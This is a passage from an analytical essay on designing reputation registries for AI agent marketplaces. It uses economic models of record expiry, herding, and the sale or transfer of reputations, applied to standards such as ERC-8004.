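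His second finding shows the drawback of expiry. The old bankruptcies still contained useful information after ten years, and lenders who could no longer see them took risks they did not know about. The benefit to borrowers may also be narrower than hoped. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Will Dobbie and co-authors, 2020) found that removing a bankruptcy from the report increased borrowing but had no detectable effect on employment or earnings. An agent would probably gain more from having an entry removed, since customers use its record to decide whether to hire it.

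### When a long record makes customers lenient

Long records can also weaken each customer's reason to punish a seller that cheats. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2024 result by Pei, in which customers see how many times a seller cheated in its last K jobs but not in what order. Customers as a group do best only if K is below a certain cutoff. A longer record lets more customers see an offence, but one offence in a long list looks less alarming.

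In the seller example, suppose good work is worth 6 to a customer who pays 5 for it. The customer gains 1 from an honest job and loses 5 when cheated, so hiring is worthwhile if the chance of being cheated is below one in six. If the record covers ten jobs and the seller cheats on every tenth, each customer sees nine good jobs and one bad one, estimates the risk at one in ten, and hires. Over ten jobs, the seller earns 14 instead of the 10 it would earn honestly, and its customers' total gain falls from 10 to 4. If the record covered only five jobs, a seller that cheated once in five would look too risky to hire.

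Showing the order of entries would stop this trick, because the tenth customer could see that the last offence was about to drop off the list. But visible dates would again let customers hire excluded agents early. A published verdict is safer than a count or a dated list. If the registry lists any agent with a recent, confirmed offence as in bad standing, customers cannot treat the offence as one bad job in ten.

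Very short records have their own weakness, which economists call a reputation bubble. An agent that has recently cheated may work well for a while because it wants a clean record. Customers who see the bad entry understand this, so they hire the agent anyway and trust it more as the entry gets older. When the entry disappears, the agent cheats a customer who cannot see the earlier offence, while those who helped it rebuild its record lose nothing. Suppose the record covers five jobs, half of all agents are honest by nature, and the rest repeat this cycle. Agents with clean records then cheat one in seven of the customers who hire them. Customers would stop hiring only if the rate reached one in six, so the bubble can continue indefinitely.

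### Why good agents stay untried

Good entries can also last too long if they draw all the work to a few established agents. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch set out the basic theory in a 1992 paper on information cascades, in which people copy earlier choices and ignore what they know themselves. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains the theory with three people, Ann, Bob and Carol, who choose in turn.

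Suppose that a new agent is equally likely to be good or bad, and that each customer runs a private test that is right two times in three. Ann hires the agent if it passes her test. Bob sees her choice but not her result. If Ann hires the agent but it fails Bob's test, the evidence is evenly balanced and he tosses a coin. Suppose Carol sees that both have hired it. The probability of both hiring it is 5/9 if the agent is good and 2/9 if it is bad, so the odds are 5 to 2 that it is good. If it then fails Carol's own test, the odds fall to 5 to 4, and she still hires it. Because she would hire it whatever her test showed, her choice gives the next customer no new information, and every later customer hires it for the same reason.

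Two early refusals have the opposite effect. With these numbers, there is a 29 per cent chance that every later customer refuses a good agent. One customer relying on a single test would wrongly refuse it 33 per cent of the time, so a long line of customers is hardly more accurate than one. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a real case in which transplant patients turned down good kidneys because earlier patients had refused them.

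The usual reply is that cascades start when people can see others' choices but not their evidence. If Ann and Bob published their test results, the results would accumulate and the crowd would eventually be right. A little new information can also break a cascade. A registry should therefore publish how jobs turned out, not just how often customers hired an agent. But customers have no results to publish for an agent nobody has hired.

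Koh and Li (2025) proved in *Balanced Social Learning* that customers choosing between two good options may abandon one of them for ever, however informative each past result is. In their model, each option is either good or bad, customers have personal preferences between the two, and everybody can read the results of past choices. Suppose the options are agents A and B, and that no preference is worth more than half of what quality is worth. If A is 80 per cent likely to be good and B 25 per cent, the gap of 55 points outweighs any preference, so nobody hires B and no new results about B appear. If A is bad, customers will eventually learn this from its results and turn to B. If A is good, they may never try B, and if B is good too, customers who would have preferred it lose out. If at least one option is bad, customers eventually choose well.

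They suggest two remedies. The first is to publish nothing during a trial period, while customers still choose according to their preferences, and then release all the results at once. This conflicts with deterrence. In the seller example, an agent that cheats every customer during a silent period of three rounds earns 13.55, compared with 10 for a lifetime of honest work. The agent stays honest only if the silence lasts no more than two rounds. A registry that takes longer than that to confirm a complaint has the same problem.

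Koh and Li's second remedy is to report bad news in full but group good reviews together, so that an excellent review and a good one look the same. The reputations of good agents then rise slowly and together, and neither gets so far ahead that customers abandon the other. Koh and Li suggest letting customers report fraud while showing favourable reviews only in broad groups. This suits a record of cheating much better, because reports of fraud still appear at once. It works only if bad news is rare and good results vary little. If news comes mainly as spectacular successes, the first agent to have one takes all the business.

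Hadfield and Koh cite Koh and Li's work as a reason to censor or erase records. That work supports withholding some entries but gives little support to expiry. In the schemes that choose which results to publish, the registry never retracts a published result. The model also assumes quality is fixed, so it does not cover agents that decide whether to cheat.

No way of publishing results can fully solve the problem for a newcomer facing an established rival, so somebody has to give the newcomer work. Suppose customers think the established agent is 70 per cent likely to be good and the newcomer 30 per cent, and that preferences are worth at most a fifth as much as quality. At first, everybody hires the established agent. Koh and Li's formula implies that, when both agents are good, even the best publishing policy leaves the newcomer untried about 57 per cent of the time.

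Prices may do part of this job, since a neglected agent can offer a discount. *Pricing in a Duopoly with Observational Learning* finds that in its model of two competing sellers, customers never settle on the wrong one in equilibrium. In the fixed-price model of *Herding Prices* (Lukyanov and Azova, 2025), customers do sometimes herd onto the wrong choice, but this becomes rarer as their information improves or searching gets easier. Software makes searching very easy, which is a reason to expect less herding among AI customers. But discounts have a limit. In the seller example, an honest agent can cut its price from 5 to 4 before it starts to lose money.

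### Customers that run on the same model

AI customers may also herd more because copies of one agent may work for many firms. Hadfield and Koh warn that these copies may all make the same mistake, so that their errors do not cancel out. They compare this with the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall in share prices that erased about $1 trillion of market value in 15 minutes.

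The transplant patients and Carol ignored evidence of their own, whereas copies of one model may have only one piece of evidence to share. Suppose that eleven customers each publish a result from the test that is right two times in three. If the tests are independent, a majority misjudges a good agent 12 per cent of the time. If all eleven customers run the same model and it makes the same judgement each time, they misjudge the agent 33 per cent of the time, as one customer would. Their agreement looks like strong evidence, which makes the mistake harder to correct.

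Koh and Li's model adds a second danger. Different preferences keep customers trying different agents, so customers who all choose alike may abandon a good one. If they truly wanted the same thing, losing one of two good agents wouldn't hurt them, because the other would serve everybody. The worst case is when operators have different needs but use the same AI model to choose, and it picks the same favourite for all of them. Neither danger depends on how old the entries are, so expiry is a poor remedy for both. A marketplace could instead treat ratings from customers that run on the same AI model as partly repeating each other.

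### Rules a registry could use

| Rule | What it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | Honest agents return after an accident | Customers who know the date may hire a cheat early |
| Random end | Nobody can anticipate the end of an exclusion | Some agents wait much longer than others for the same offence |
| Decay, where entries lose weight with age | Repeat offenders stay out for longer | A formula that weighs bad entries against good ones can hide a fresh offence |
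| Reset when the model changes | Old results cannot sell a new agent | Operators can change models to clear a bad record |
| Sealing, where only investigators see old entries | Patterns of misconduct stay visible to somebody | Somebody has to choose the investigators |
| Guaranteed trials | Newcomers can show what they can do | Cheats can take the trial jobs too |

A fixed window should be measured in time rather than jobs. If customers refuse an agent outright, it does no jobs, so an entry set to expire after seven jobs would never expire. The length should depend on how much income the agent loses. A calendar limit like those in credit reporting would make little sense, because an agent that does a job a minute would miss about 43,000 jobs in a month. Its operator is also unlikely to discount income by 10 per cent for a one-minute delay. With a discount factor of 0.999 per round, a five-round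 exclusion deters cheating if all cheating is recorded immediately.

If bad entries lose weight over time, an agent is excluded for less time after a first accident than after a second offence soon afterwards. Suppose a bad entry starts with a weight of 1 and keeps 90 per cent of its weight each round, and customers refuse an agent while its total is above 0.45. A first entry then excludes the agent for seven rounds. If the agent gets another as soon as it returns, the remaining weight of the old entry adds to that of the new one, and the agent is excluded for ten rounds. The registry should total bad entries separately from good ones, because a thousand good entries would otherwise outweigh a recent fraud.

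It makes sense to reset entries about skill when an agent's model changes, since they describe a configuration that no longer exists. Entries about cheating must not be reset, because an operator can change its model whenever it likes and could do so to erase them. The proposal by Hu and colleagues to reset an agent's reputation after every change has this weakness unless a separate record of cheating stays with the operator.

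The exclusion also has to cover the operator. Otherwise, with a seven-round window and eight identities, an operator could cheat in every round by using each identity in turn, because each one's entry would expire before its next use.

Sealing entries lets the registry forgive accidents and still detect a pattern. At an error rate of 2 per cent, an honest agent gets two false entries in 100 jobs on average, and only about one honest agent in a thousand gets eight or more. An investigator who finds eight sealed entries in an agent's last 100 jobs therefore has good reason to look closer, even though customers see only the latest. Anything written openly on a blockchain can't be sealed, because anybody can keep a copy, so the registry has to keep the text of entries elsewhere from the start.

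Guaranteed trials deal with herding directly. A marketplace could send, say, one job in twenty to agents with little or no recent evidence, including those returning from an exclusion. The jobs should be small, and customers should pay only after checking the work, so that a cheat gains nothing by collecting trials under new names. The marketplace should choose the agents at random, because customers that all run on the same model might otherwise pick the same newcomer.

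## Whether a record may be sold: the economic arguments

A newcomer that doesn't want to wait for a trial job could buy an established agent's identity, if the registry allows it. The agent's record is transferable if it passes to the buyer along with the identity. Customers would then trust the new owner for work that somebody else did, which seems a good reason to ban such sales. Economists have also found a serious argument for allowing them, which concerns agents that are about to stop work.

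### The last job

The seller in the example stays honest because cheating would cost it 9 in future income. On its last job it has no future income to lose, so it gains 4 by cheating. Now suppose its operator can sell the identity afterwards. Honest work then earns 1 plus the price of an identity with a clean record, and cheating earns 5 plus the price of one with a tainted record. The seller therefore stays honest on its last job if the clean identity sells for at least 4 more than the tainted one.

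Whether anybody would pay that much depends on how customers treat newcomers. If customers trust newcomers at once, an old name is worth nothing. If they make newcomers wait six rounds, a new seller can expect to earn 5.31 in total and the owner of an established name 10, so a newcomer would pay up to 4.69 for the name. Nobody would pay for a tainted name, because a new one is free. The wait that deters restarts therefore also makes the price of a clean name high enough to give its owner a reason to do the last job honestly. The buyer has a reason to behave well too, since cheating once and then starting again as an honest newcomer would earn it 9.78, slightly less than the 10 it can expect from staying honest.

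The option to sell can also restrain an operator that is merely impatient. At a discount factor of 0.7, the operator's future income is worth only 2.33 to it, so it would normally cheat to gain 4. If it can sell its name to a more patient operator for 4.69 straight after the job, it would lose more by cheating than it would gain.

The argument goes back to *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (Kreps, 1990), which separates a long-lived name from its short-lived owners. In the simplest case, each owner buys the name at a price p, does one job, and can then resell the name for p, unless the owner cheats, which makes the name worthless. In the seller example, with the resale one round later, an honest owner earns 1 − p + 0.9p and a cheat earns 5 − p. Honesty is therefore at least as profitable as cheating if 0.9p is at least 4, so p has to be at least 4.44. Buying the name is worthwhile for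 an honest owner up to a price of 10, where the loss from the delayed resale equals the profit from the job. At any price in between, a chain of owners who each care only about one job and one resale can stay honest indefinitely.

The chain holds only if everybody expects it to. Hakenes and Peitz (2006), in *Observable Reputation Trading*, point out that Kreps's model also has equilibria in which a name has no value. If customers think a bought name means nothing, no newcomer will pay for it, so the present owner has nothing to sell and cheats. The chain also fails if trading has a known end, because the last owner will find no buyer.

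### A market in which names always sell

Steven Tadelis, an economist, gave names a value that does not depend on such expectations. In *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2002), customers value a good record because it tells them something about the seller. The model works like this:

1. Good sellers succeed with a fixed probability. The others are opportunists, who choose how hard to work. At full effort they succeed as often as good sellers, and with no effort they always fail.
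2. Each seller works for two periods. The generations overlap, so young sellers work alongside old ones.
3. The record belongs to the name. A seller can keep its name, take a new one for nothing, or buy one from a retiring seller.
4. Customers see a name's record, but not the owner's age or whether the name has changed hands. They pay in advance, and compete until they pay what they expect the job to be worth.

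A seller earns more under a name with a past success than under a new name, because good sellers succeed more often and sellers who fail take new names. Customers cannot tell a newcomer who buys a successful name from the seller who earned the record, so the newcomer is willing to pay the difference in earnings, and that difference is the price of the name.

This price gives old opportunists the same incentive to work as young ones, and Tadelis calls such incentives "ageless". A young seller who succeeds keeps the name and earns the difference in the next period, while an old one who succeeds sells the name and receives the same sum at once.

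The simplest version of the model, in which the market closes after two periods, shows how much this can matter. Suppose that half of all sellers are good, that good sellers succeed 80 per cent of the time, and that a success is worth 1 to the customer. Suppose also that both types of newcomer are equally likely to buy a name, and that the cost of effort rises with its square, at a rate that leads opportunists to work at half of full effort in the first period when names can be sold. In the second period, customers pay 0.47 for a job under a successful name and 0.30 under a new one, so a successful name sells for 0.17. If nobody could sell a name, old opportunists would not work at all, while young ones would work slightly harder in the first period, at 53 per cent of full effort, because customers would trust a good record more.

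### Who bids most for a good name

The market does less well at getting good names to good sellers. Tadelis had already proved in *What's in a Name?* (1999) that no equilibrium exists in which only good sellers buy good names. That model leaves out effort, so a seller's quality is fixed. Good sellers have a reason to bid more, because they can keep up a good record once they own it. But they have less need to buy one than bad sellers, who cannot build their own. If only good sellers bought good names, customers would attribute a failure under such a name to bad luck, and the name would keep most of its value. That would make it very attractive to a bad seller, who expects to fail.

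Mailath and Samuelson (2000), in *Who Wants a Good Reputation?*, reached a more detailed result for markets that firms leave only occasionally. In their model, only competent firms can choose to work hard. Competent entrants are most likely to buy an average reputation and improve it. Inept entrants prefer either a very high reputation, which they run down, or a very low one.

A calculation shows why the middle suits competent buyers. Suppose that competent firms do good work 90 per cent of the time and inept firms 20 per cent, and that customers do not know about the sale. After each job they revise their estimate of the chance that the firm is competent:

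| Customers' estimate when the name is sold | Average estimate after one job by a competent buyer | Average estimate after one job by an inept buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 4% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 95% | 96% | 76% |

A competent buyer has the greatest advantage over an inept one with a middling record. At an estimate of 50 per cent, a competent owner ends up about 50 points ahead of an inept one. At 95 per cent the gap is only 20 points, because the competent owner's reputation has little room to improve and the inept owner still benefits from the good name for a while. At 5 per cent it is only 13 points, because even a good job leaves customers doubtful.

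In the seller example all agents are equally able, so the bidding is between buyers who intend to work honestly and buyers who intend to cheat. With a six-round wait for newcomers, an honest buyer would pay up to 4.69 for a clean name. A buyer that cheats at every opportunity, and waits six rounds after each offence, would earn 9.58 with the name and 5.09 without it, so it would pay up to 4.49 and the honest buyer would narrowly outbid it. With a five-round wait, the cheat would outbid the honest buyer by 4.37 to 4.10. For any length of wait, the honest buyer outbids the cheat only if honesty already pays better than cheating for an agent that owns a name, so a market for names cannot correct a record system whose penalties are too weak.

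The result is worse for names that attract unusually large jobs. If a name brings in one job that earns a cheat 12 and an honest worker 1, the honest buyer still offers 4.69, while the cheat would pay more than 11.

### When a market for names causes cheating

Filipovich (2002), in *Trading in Names under Moral Hazard*, disputes the last-job argument itself. The paper studies several small economies in which sellers work for one or two periods, customers cannot see who has bought a name, and, in most cases, trading eventually stops. Some sellers are honest by nature and the rest are opportunists. A single act of cheating shows that a seller is an opportunist. In the terms of the seller example, the main argument runs as follows:

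1. An old opportunist does its last job honestly only if a clean name sells for at least 4.
2. If every young seller is honest, they all have clean names. A clean name then tells customers nothing about its owner, so nobody pays for it.
3. A clean name can therefore have a price only if some young opportunists cheat. They cheat only if the 4 they gain is at least as much as a clean name would earn them later.
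4. No buyer pays more for a name than it will earn. The price is thus below 4, and old opportunists cheat as well.

The argument requires that honest sellers not buy more of the names than opportunists do. If they did, a clean name would be informative even if all young sellers were honest. In Filipovich's model, honest sellers have no reason to outbid opportunists, because both types can build and use a good name equally well.

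Trade in names can also make young sellers cheat more, through an effect Filipovich calls "watering down". Suppose half of all sellers are honest by nature, the rest are opportunists, and half of the young opportunists cheat when names can't be sold. Among sellers with a clean record, 67 per cent are then honest by nature. Once names are for sale, new opportunists buy some of them and the share falls to 60 per cent. Customers pay less for a clean record, so more young opportunists decide it is not worth earning. By Filipovich's formulas, the market settles only when three-quarters of the young opportunists cheat.

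Some sellers may also cheat first and buy a clean name afterwards. Filipovich found that this left the amount of cheating unchanged at best, and at worst returned the market to where it would be if nobody built a reputation. In the seller example, an agent that does this every round earns 5 minus the price of a name, so honest work pays at least as well only if a name costs 4 or more. That is also the minimum price that keeps a retiring agent honest.

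Filipovich acknowledges that the model is special, and two of its features explain much of the disagreement with Tadelis. In Tadelis's model, even a hard-working seller sometimes fails, but good sellers fail less often than opportunists, so a successful name is informative even when every seller makes some effort. In Filipovich's model, honest sellers never fail. A registry that lists only proven cheating resembles Filipovich's model, because a clean record is little evidence about an agent if hardly any agents cheat. A registry that also records the quality of work is closer to Tadelis's model.

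The other feature is the end of trading, which Filipovich assumes to exclude arrangements that everybody follows only because they expect others to keep following them. Kreps's chain of owners is one such arrangement. The six-round wait is another, and it gives a clean name a price of 4.69 even if the name carries no information about its owner. The last-job argument is therefore sound for a market that makes newcomers wait and has no known end, but a designer has to be confident that customers will keep refusing newcomers, even those that offer a discount.

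### Whether customers can see the sale

In the models of Tadelis and Filipovich, the market works only because sales are secret. If customers knew that a name had just changed hands, they would treat the new owner as a newcomer, so the name would sell for nothing and old sellers would lose their reason to work. Tadelis found that making sales public can reduce the total gain to customers and sellers. The market can even collapse, according to an earlier version of *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*. In the numerical example above, a collapse would leave young opportunists working at 53 per cent of full effort and old ones not working at all.

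Customers may detect a sale even if it is never published. Filipovich shows that names do not sell if customers can tell from the length of a record that its current owner is too young to have earned it. The buyer of an old name must be able to pass for one of the sellers who really have worked that long.

Hidden changes of ownership may even help to keep good sellers working hard. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, explains that once customers are certain that a seller is competent, another good job cannot improve their opinion, so the seller may stop trying. If there is always a small chance that the seller has changed, customers never become certain, and the seller has to keep proving itself. Secret sales are one source of such doubt, but they harm customers who end up dealing with an inept new owner.

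In later models, a name can keep its value even when customers know it has been sold. Hakenes and Peitz describe the sale of doctors' practices in Germany, where patients will almost certainly notice a new doctor. Doctors earn more from privately insured patients, who are also more likely to leave, and practices with many of them sell at a premium. In the model, patients discover how good a doctor is at the first treatment. A bad doctor who buys a practice full of private patients soon loses many of them, while a good doctor keeps them and so can afford to pay more. Good doctors therefore buy from good doctors, and patients are right to stay after a sale. Yet Hakenes and Peitz cite a guide for doctors which estimates that about 30 per cent of private patients switch when a practice changes hands.

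This result depends on repeat customers. The doctor buys a set of patients who know the practice, and the practice's name means nothing to anyone else. The quality of treatment is also fixed, so a doctor cannot choose to cheat.

Deb (2012), in *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names*, makes neither assumption. Every seller in the main model works for one period and then sells its name, so customers always know that the current owner did not earn the record. Competent sellers can work hard or be lazy, and incompetent ones always fail. Deb's dissertation, *Essays in Economic Theory* (2008), gives an example with two kinds of name, valued and cheap. A valued name becomes cheap after a failure, and a cheap name regains its value one period later, even if its owner has failed again.

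Suppose that half of all sellers are competent, hard work succeeds 90 per cent of the time, a success is worth 1 to the customer, and income one period later is worth 0.9 times as much. Deb's formulas then give a valued name a price of 0.33. Competent sellers all buy valued names, because they can probably resell them at full price. An incompetent seller knows that a valued name would lose its value, so it does just as well to buy a cheap name, fail, and sell the name once its value has recovered. Only incompetent sellers use cheap names, so customers pay nothing for their work. Of the sellers with valued names, 69 per cent are competent, so customers pay them 0.62.

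The price of a name gives competent sellers a fairly weak reason to work. In this example, they work hard only if doing so costs less than 26 per cent of what a success is worth. Deb shows that other rules for changing a name's status, some of which rely partly on chance, can raise the limit to 67 per cent. In the seller example, honest work costs 4, and the previous section assumed that it is worth 6 to the customer, so even the best rule would only just be enough. The model also has an equilibrium in which everybody is lazy and names do not sell.

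Deb also compares public and secret sales in a version where sellers work for two periods. The market for names can survive when sales are public. As long as competent sellers keep working hard, public and secret sales produce the same total gain but divide it differently. Compared with secret sales, public sales leave customers at least as well off if only competent sellers buy valued names, but worse off if some incompetent sellers buy them too.

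### When the seller is software

An AI agent need not retire, which removes much of the case for a market in records. The seller in the example already has 9 to lose on every job but the last, and an operator can keep using an agent's name after replacing the model. Some agents do stop work because their operators find a better use for their computers or close the business. But if the record follows the operator, as an earlier section recommended, an operator that retires one of ten agents could still lose the income from the other nine. The last-job problem then arises only when the operator leaves the market, and it would then be selling its whole business.

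An operator who sells an agent's name can also sell the model, prompt and tools that produced its record, whereas a retiring doctor cannot hand over his skill. In their survey *Seller Reputation*, Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008) distinguish uncertainty about what a seller is able to do from uncertainty about what it chooses to do. Selling the system with the name reduces the first kind, because the old entries still describe the agent that customers will get. It does not reduce the second, because the new operator can rewrite the agent's instructions on the day of the sale. If the operator sells only the name, customers face both kinds of uncertainty.

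Including the system in the sale has a less obvious drawback. Competent buyers outbid inept ones for a doctor's practice, and for an average reputation in Mailath and Samuelson's model, because they expect to do better work. If any buyer can run the same good system, competent buyers lose most of that advantage. The buyers then differ mainly in whether they intend to cheat, and in the seller example the honest buyer outbids the dishonest one by 4.69 to 4.49.

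The strongest argument against a market is that AI agents' identities are cheap to copy. In Tadelis's model, only successful sellers who retire have good names to sell, so the supply is limited. But an operator of AI agents can register a thousand identities, let them age, and sell them all. No newcomer will pay 4.69 for a name it could produce for a few cents. Once the price falls below 4, a retiring agent cheats on its last job, and a cheat can afford a new name every round. To keep the price up, each new identity must have a cost that copying cannot reduce. Requiring one unpaid job for a genuine customer would be enough, because honest work costs the agent 4. The customer must be genuine because an agent need not do any work for a fake customer created by its own operator.

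Copies also let a buyer use up a name's reputation much faster than a person could. In these models, an owner serves one customer at a time, or a fixed number. A buyer that means to cheat can cut its price from 5 to 4, which leaves no profit on honest work, and run a hundred copies under the same name. If it attracts a hundred customers before the first bad entry appears, it collects 400. No honest buyer could pay as much for the name as such a cheat would.

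Sales of agents are also hard to classify as public or secret. On a public blockchain anybody can see an identity move from one account to another, which puts ERC-8004 closer to Deb's model than to Tadelis's. But the same operator may own both accounts, so a visible transfer need not be a sale. An operator can also sell the company that owns the account, or hand over the account's secret key, without changing anything on the blockchain. Customers of AI agents therefore face a mix of declared and hidden sales that none of these models covers, because honest sellers are likely to declare a sale and a buyer that intends to cheat has a strong reason to hide it. Hakenes and Peitz's result gives little reassurance here, because an agent that serves each customer once has no loyal customers to pass on.

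## Rules for transferring an agent that has a record

Economic models differ on whether a market for good names makes sellers more honest. In 2012 Thomas Pfeiffer, Lily Tran, Coco Krumme and David Rand reported an experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could earn a good reputation by how they played or buy one from somebody else. Trade raised or lowered the overall rate of cooperation, depending on how the researchers set up the game. Participants paid more for a good reputation when it was worth more in the prisoner's dilemma.

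In the seller example, the same market can have both effects. A clean name is worth 4.69 when newcomers must wait six rounds, which is enough to keep a retiring seller honest, but only 2.71 when they must wait three, and then the seller cheats its last customer. Without the market, a persistent cheat must wait three rounds after each offence, so it cheats one customer every four rounds. If enough names are for sale, it can skip the wait by buying a clean name after each offence. It then cheats a customer every round and keeps 2.29 after paying for the name.

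In another experiment, reported in *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure* (Antonioni, Sánchez and Tomassini, 2016), people could pay to make their past play look more cooperative than it was. This left overall cooperation practically unchanged, although, as the title indicates, those who cheated benefited. The buyer of an agent with a good record is in a similar position, because customers see conduct that isn't the buyer's own. But nobody had earned the reputation that these participants bought, so the experiment does not test whether the prospect of a sale makes sellers behave well.

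### Adding audits

Random checks can make a market for reputations work better. *Identity Management and Tradable Reputation* (Xu, Chen and Whinston, 2018) models a market with no fixed end in which sellers trade reputations and good sellers find effort easier than bad ones do. The marketplace audits some products at random and withholds payment for any that fail. In one equilibrium, a seller's reputation reveals exactly how good the seller is and how hard it works, even though anybody can buy a reputation. In Tadelis's model, by contrast, good and bad sellers both end up with good names.

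Xu and colleagues also found that frequent audits can substitute for harsh reputation penalties. The seller example can put numbers on this. Suppose that the marketplace holds each payment until it has decided whether to audit, that it audits a share *a* of all jobs, and that an audit always detects cheating. A seller that cheats once, waits *w* rounds and then works honestly gains nothing if

5 × (1 − *a*) + 10 × 0.9^(*w* + 1) ≤ 10.

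If an audit means repeating the job, at a cost of 4, the choices look like this:

| Wait for new names | Share of jobs to audit | Cost of audits per job | What an honest newcomer loses by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 rounds | None | 0 | 4.69 |
| 5 rounds | 6.3% | 0.25 | 4.10 |
| 3 rounds | 31% | 1.25 | 2.71 |
| No wait | 80% | 3.20 | 0 |

Audits also protect the last customer of a retiring seller. With a three-round wait, a seller whose name is worth less than 4 still earns more by working honestly and then selling the name (3.71) than by cheating (3.44 on average). But these audits cost more than the seller's profit of 1 per job. Unless checking is much cheaper than doing the work, a marketplace can use audits to shorten the wait slightly but not to replace it.

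### What a buyer gets on ERC-8004

Under ERC-8004, an agent's ratings pass to whoever buys its token, because the Reputation Registry stores them under the agent's number, not the owner's account. According to Ethereum's draft, people can transfer agents with the same applications they use for digital collectibles, and the new owner can replace the file that describes the agent and its services.

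According to Xiong and colleagues, the registry automatically clears one item on transfer, the agent's payment address, and the new owner has to prove control of the next address with a signature. This stops customers from paying the old owner by mistake, but it does not warn them that the agent has a new owner.

The first draft of *ERC-8004*, from August 2025, had no tokens and listed this kind of ownership and transfer only as a possible future direction. It gave each agent a number linked to a web domain and an account. But whoever controlled the account could replace both the domain and the account under the same number, so an operator could already hand a record to somebody else without a formal transfer.

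Transfers also weaken the ban on rating one's own agent, because the registry checks who owns or manages the agent only when the rating arrives. An operator can praise an agent it is about to buy, and the rating remains after the purchase. Operators can evade the ban just as easily by opening a second account, so transfers add little to the problem of false praise, but any rule based on ownership is weak if ownership can change at any moment.

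### How many transfers are sales

Early transfers were common, but most moved identities without any reputation. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 agents, which operators registered within eight hours on 29 January 2026. Over roughly the next two weeks, 1,816 of these agents changed accounts, in 1,961 transfers. More than four-fifths of the transfers came in the first day and a half, when hardly any agent could have done much work. About ten weeks after the launch, only 628 of the 10,000 agents had received any ratings, so at least 1,188 of the 1,816 transferred agents had no reputation to sell. Most of the ratings came from a single automated reviewer.

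Liu's table lists the sending and receiving accounts but no prices, so it cannot show how many transfers were sales. Other evidence suggests that many transfers on these registries are deliveries to users. Xiong and colleagues found that an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 new identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. Another platform, Execution Market, passed on 125 of its 194 identities. Both platforms register agents for their users and then hand them over, so counting every transfer as a sale would greatly exaggerate the trade in reputations.

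Liu's data include an identifier for each transaction, which an analyst could use to sort the transfers further:

- A payment in the opposite direction within the same transaction is strong evidence of a sale.
- If both accounts got their first coins from the same source, the owner may only be moving the agent between its own accounts.
- If an account registers many agents and passes each one on once, it is probably a platform delivering them.
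- If the agent already had ratings, and its payment address and services changed soon after the transfer, a new operator has probably taken over.

None of these tests is conclusive. A buyer can pay in dollars outside the blockchain, and two strangers may have received their first coins from the same exchange.

Some sales would not appear as transfers of the agent. Ethereum's *ERC-8217* proposes linking an ERC-8004 agent to another token, such as a digital character. Whoever owns that token would control the agent, so selling it would transfer control without changing the owner listed in the ERC-8004 registry. Customers would have to follow both tokens to know when control changes.

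### Marking a sale or resetting part of the record

A registry can allow sales but disclose them to customers. ERC-8004 comes close to this, because its transfers are public and anyone can compare the date of a transfer with the dates of the ratings. But its summary function can filter ratings only by reviewer and tag, so the average combines ratings earned under different owners. Proper disclosure would split the record at the date of the sale and calculate separate results for each owner.

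A partial reset would let the buyer keep some of the benefit of the old record. For example, customers could make the buyer of an established agent wait one round, while a new agent waits six. Even this small reset would undo the main benefit of allowing sales. The buyer could expect to earn 9 after its wait, compared with 5.31 for a newcomer, so it would pay at most 3.69 for the name, and a retiring seller would gain more by cheating its last customer than by selling. The designer could restore the seller's incentive to stay honest by making newcomers wait seven rounds, which raises the value of the name to 4.22, but every honest newcomer would then lose more.

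### Banning transfers

*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, would give each agent a single identity across all the blockchains it works on. The identity would be "soulbound", meaning that any attempt to transfer it fails. This is meant to stop buyers of agents from inheriting trust they did not earn. *TAP* acknowledges that the ban also prevents legitimate sales, and suggests that owners instead list delegated operators in the agent's description.

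The ban has a gap, because TAP leaves the ordinary ERC-8004 registries unchanged. An operator links its ERC-8004 agents to its TAP identity, and TAP combines their ratings into a score of up to 10,000. An agent with 500 perfect ratings on one blockchain would contribute a score of roughly 7,000. Penalties stay with the TAP identity permanently, even if the operator removes the link, but good ratings count only while the link is active. Nothing in the published design appears to prevent an operator from removing the link and selling the ERC-8004 agent to a buyer who then links it to another TAP identity. The buyer would get the good ratings without any of the seller's penalties.

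That doesn't protect against a buyer who intends to cheat, because the good ratings are what such a buyer wants. To stop this, TAP would have to count only the ratings an agent received under its current owner.

### Selling the system along with the name

A buyer who wants to keep an agent's quality needs the system that did the work as well as the name. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ERC-7857*, propose a token for agents whose model, memory and character definition are private. A sale works as follows:

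1. The agent's files are in encrypted storage, and the token carries their digital fingerprints.
2. A program called a prover decrypts the files, encrypts them again with a new key, and locks that key so that the buyer can open it.
3. The buyer, or an assistant acting for the buyer, signs a statement that the new files are available.
4. A contract on the blockchain checks the proofs before the token moves.

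The prover can run inside secure hardware or use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. With a zero-knowledge proof, the prover knows the new key, so it can still read the files until the owner next updates and re-encrypts them. Wu and colleagues' sample code supports only the hardware version so far.

These proofs assure the buyer of receiving the same files the seller had. They offer customers much less, because the buyer can replace the model an hour later and the proofs do not show that the seller has deleted its own copy. The fingerprints are also of limited use to customers, because encrypting the files again changes the fingerprints even if the agent is the same. The token's main interface has functions for transferring, copying and licensing an agent but none for ratings, so a marketplace would still have to decide what happens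 to the record.

### Licensing copies

Because an agent is software, a seller can also keep the agent and its record and sell a copy. Wu and colleagues' standard lets an owner clone an agent to a new token, or authorise somebody to use the agent without seeing its files. ERC-8170, a separate proposal, centres on licensed offspring, and the parent agent keeps its own record. The copy starts with an empty record of conduct, but customers can see which agent it came from.

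As long as the buyer runs the copy unchanged, customers can rely on the parent agent's record of skill. They can still make the buyer wait or put down a deposit, because that record doesn't show that the buyer is honest.

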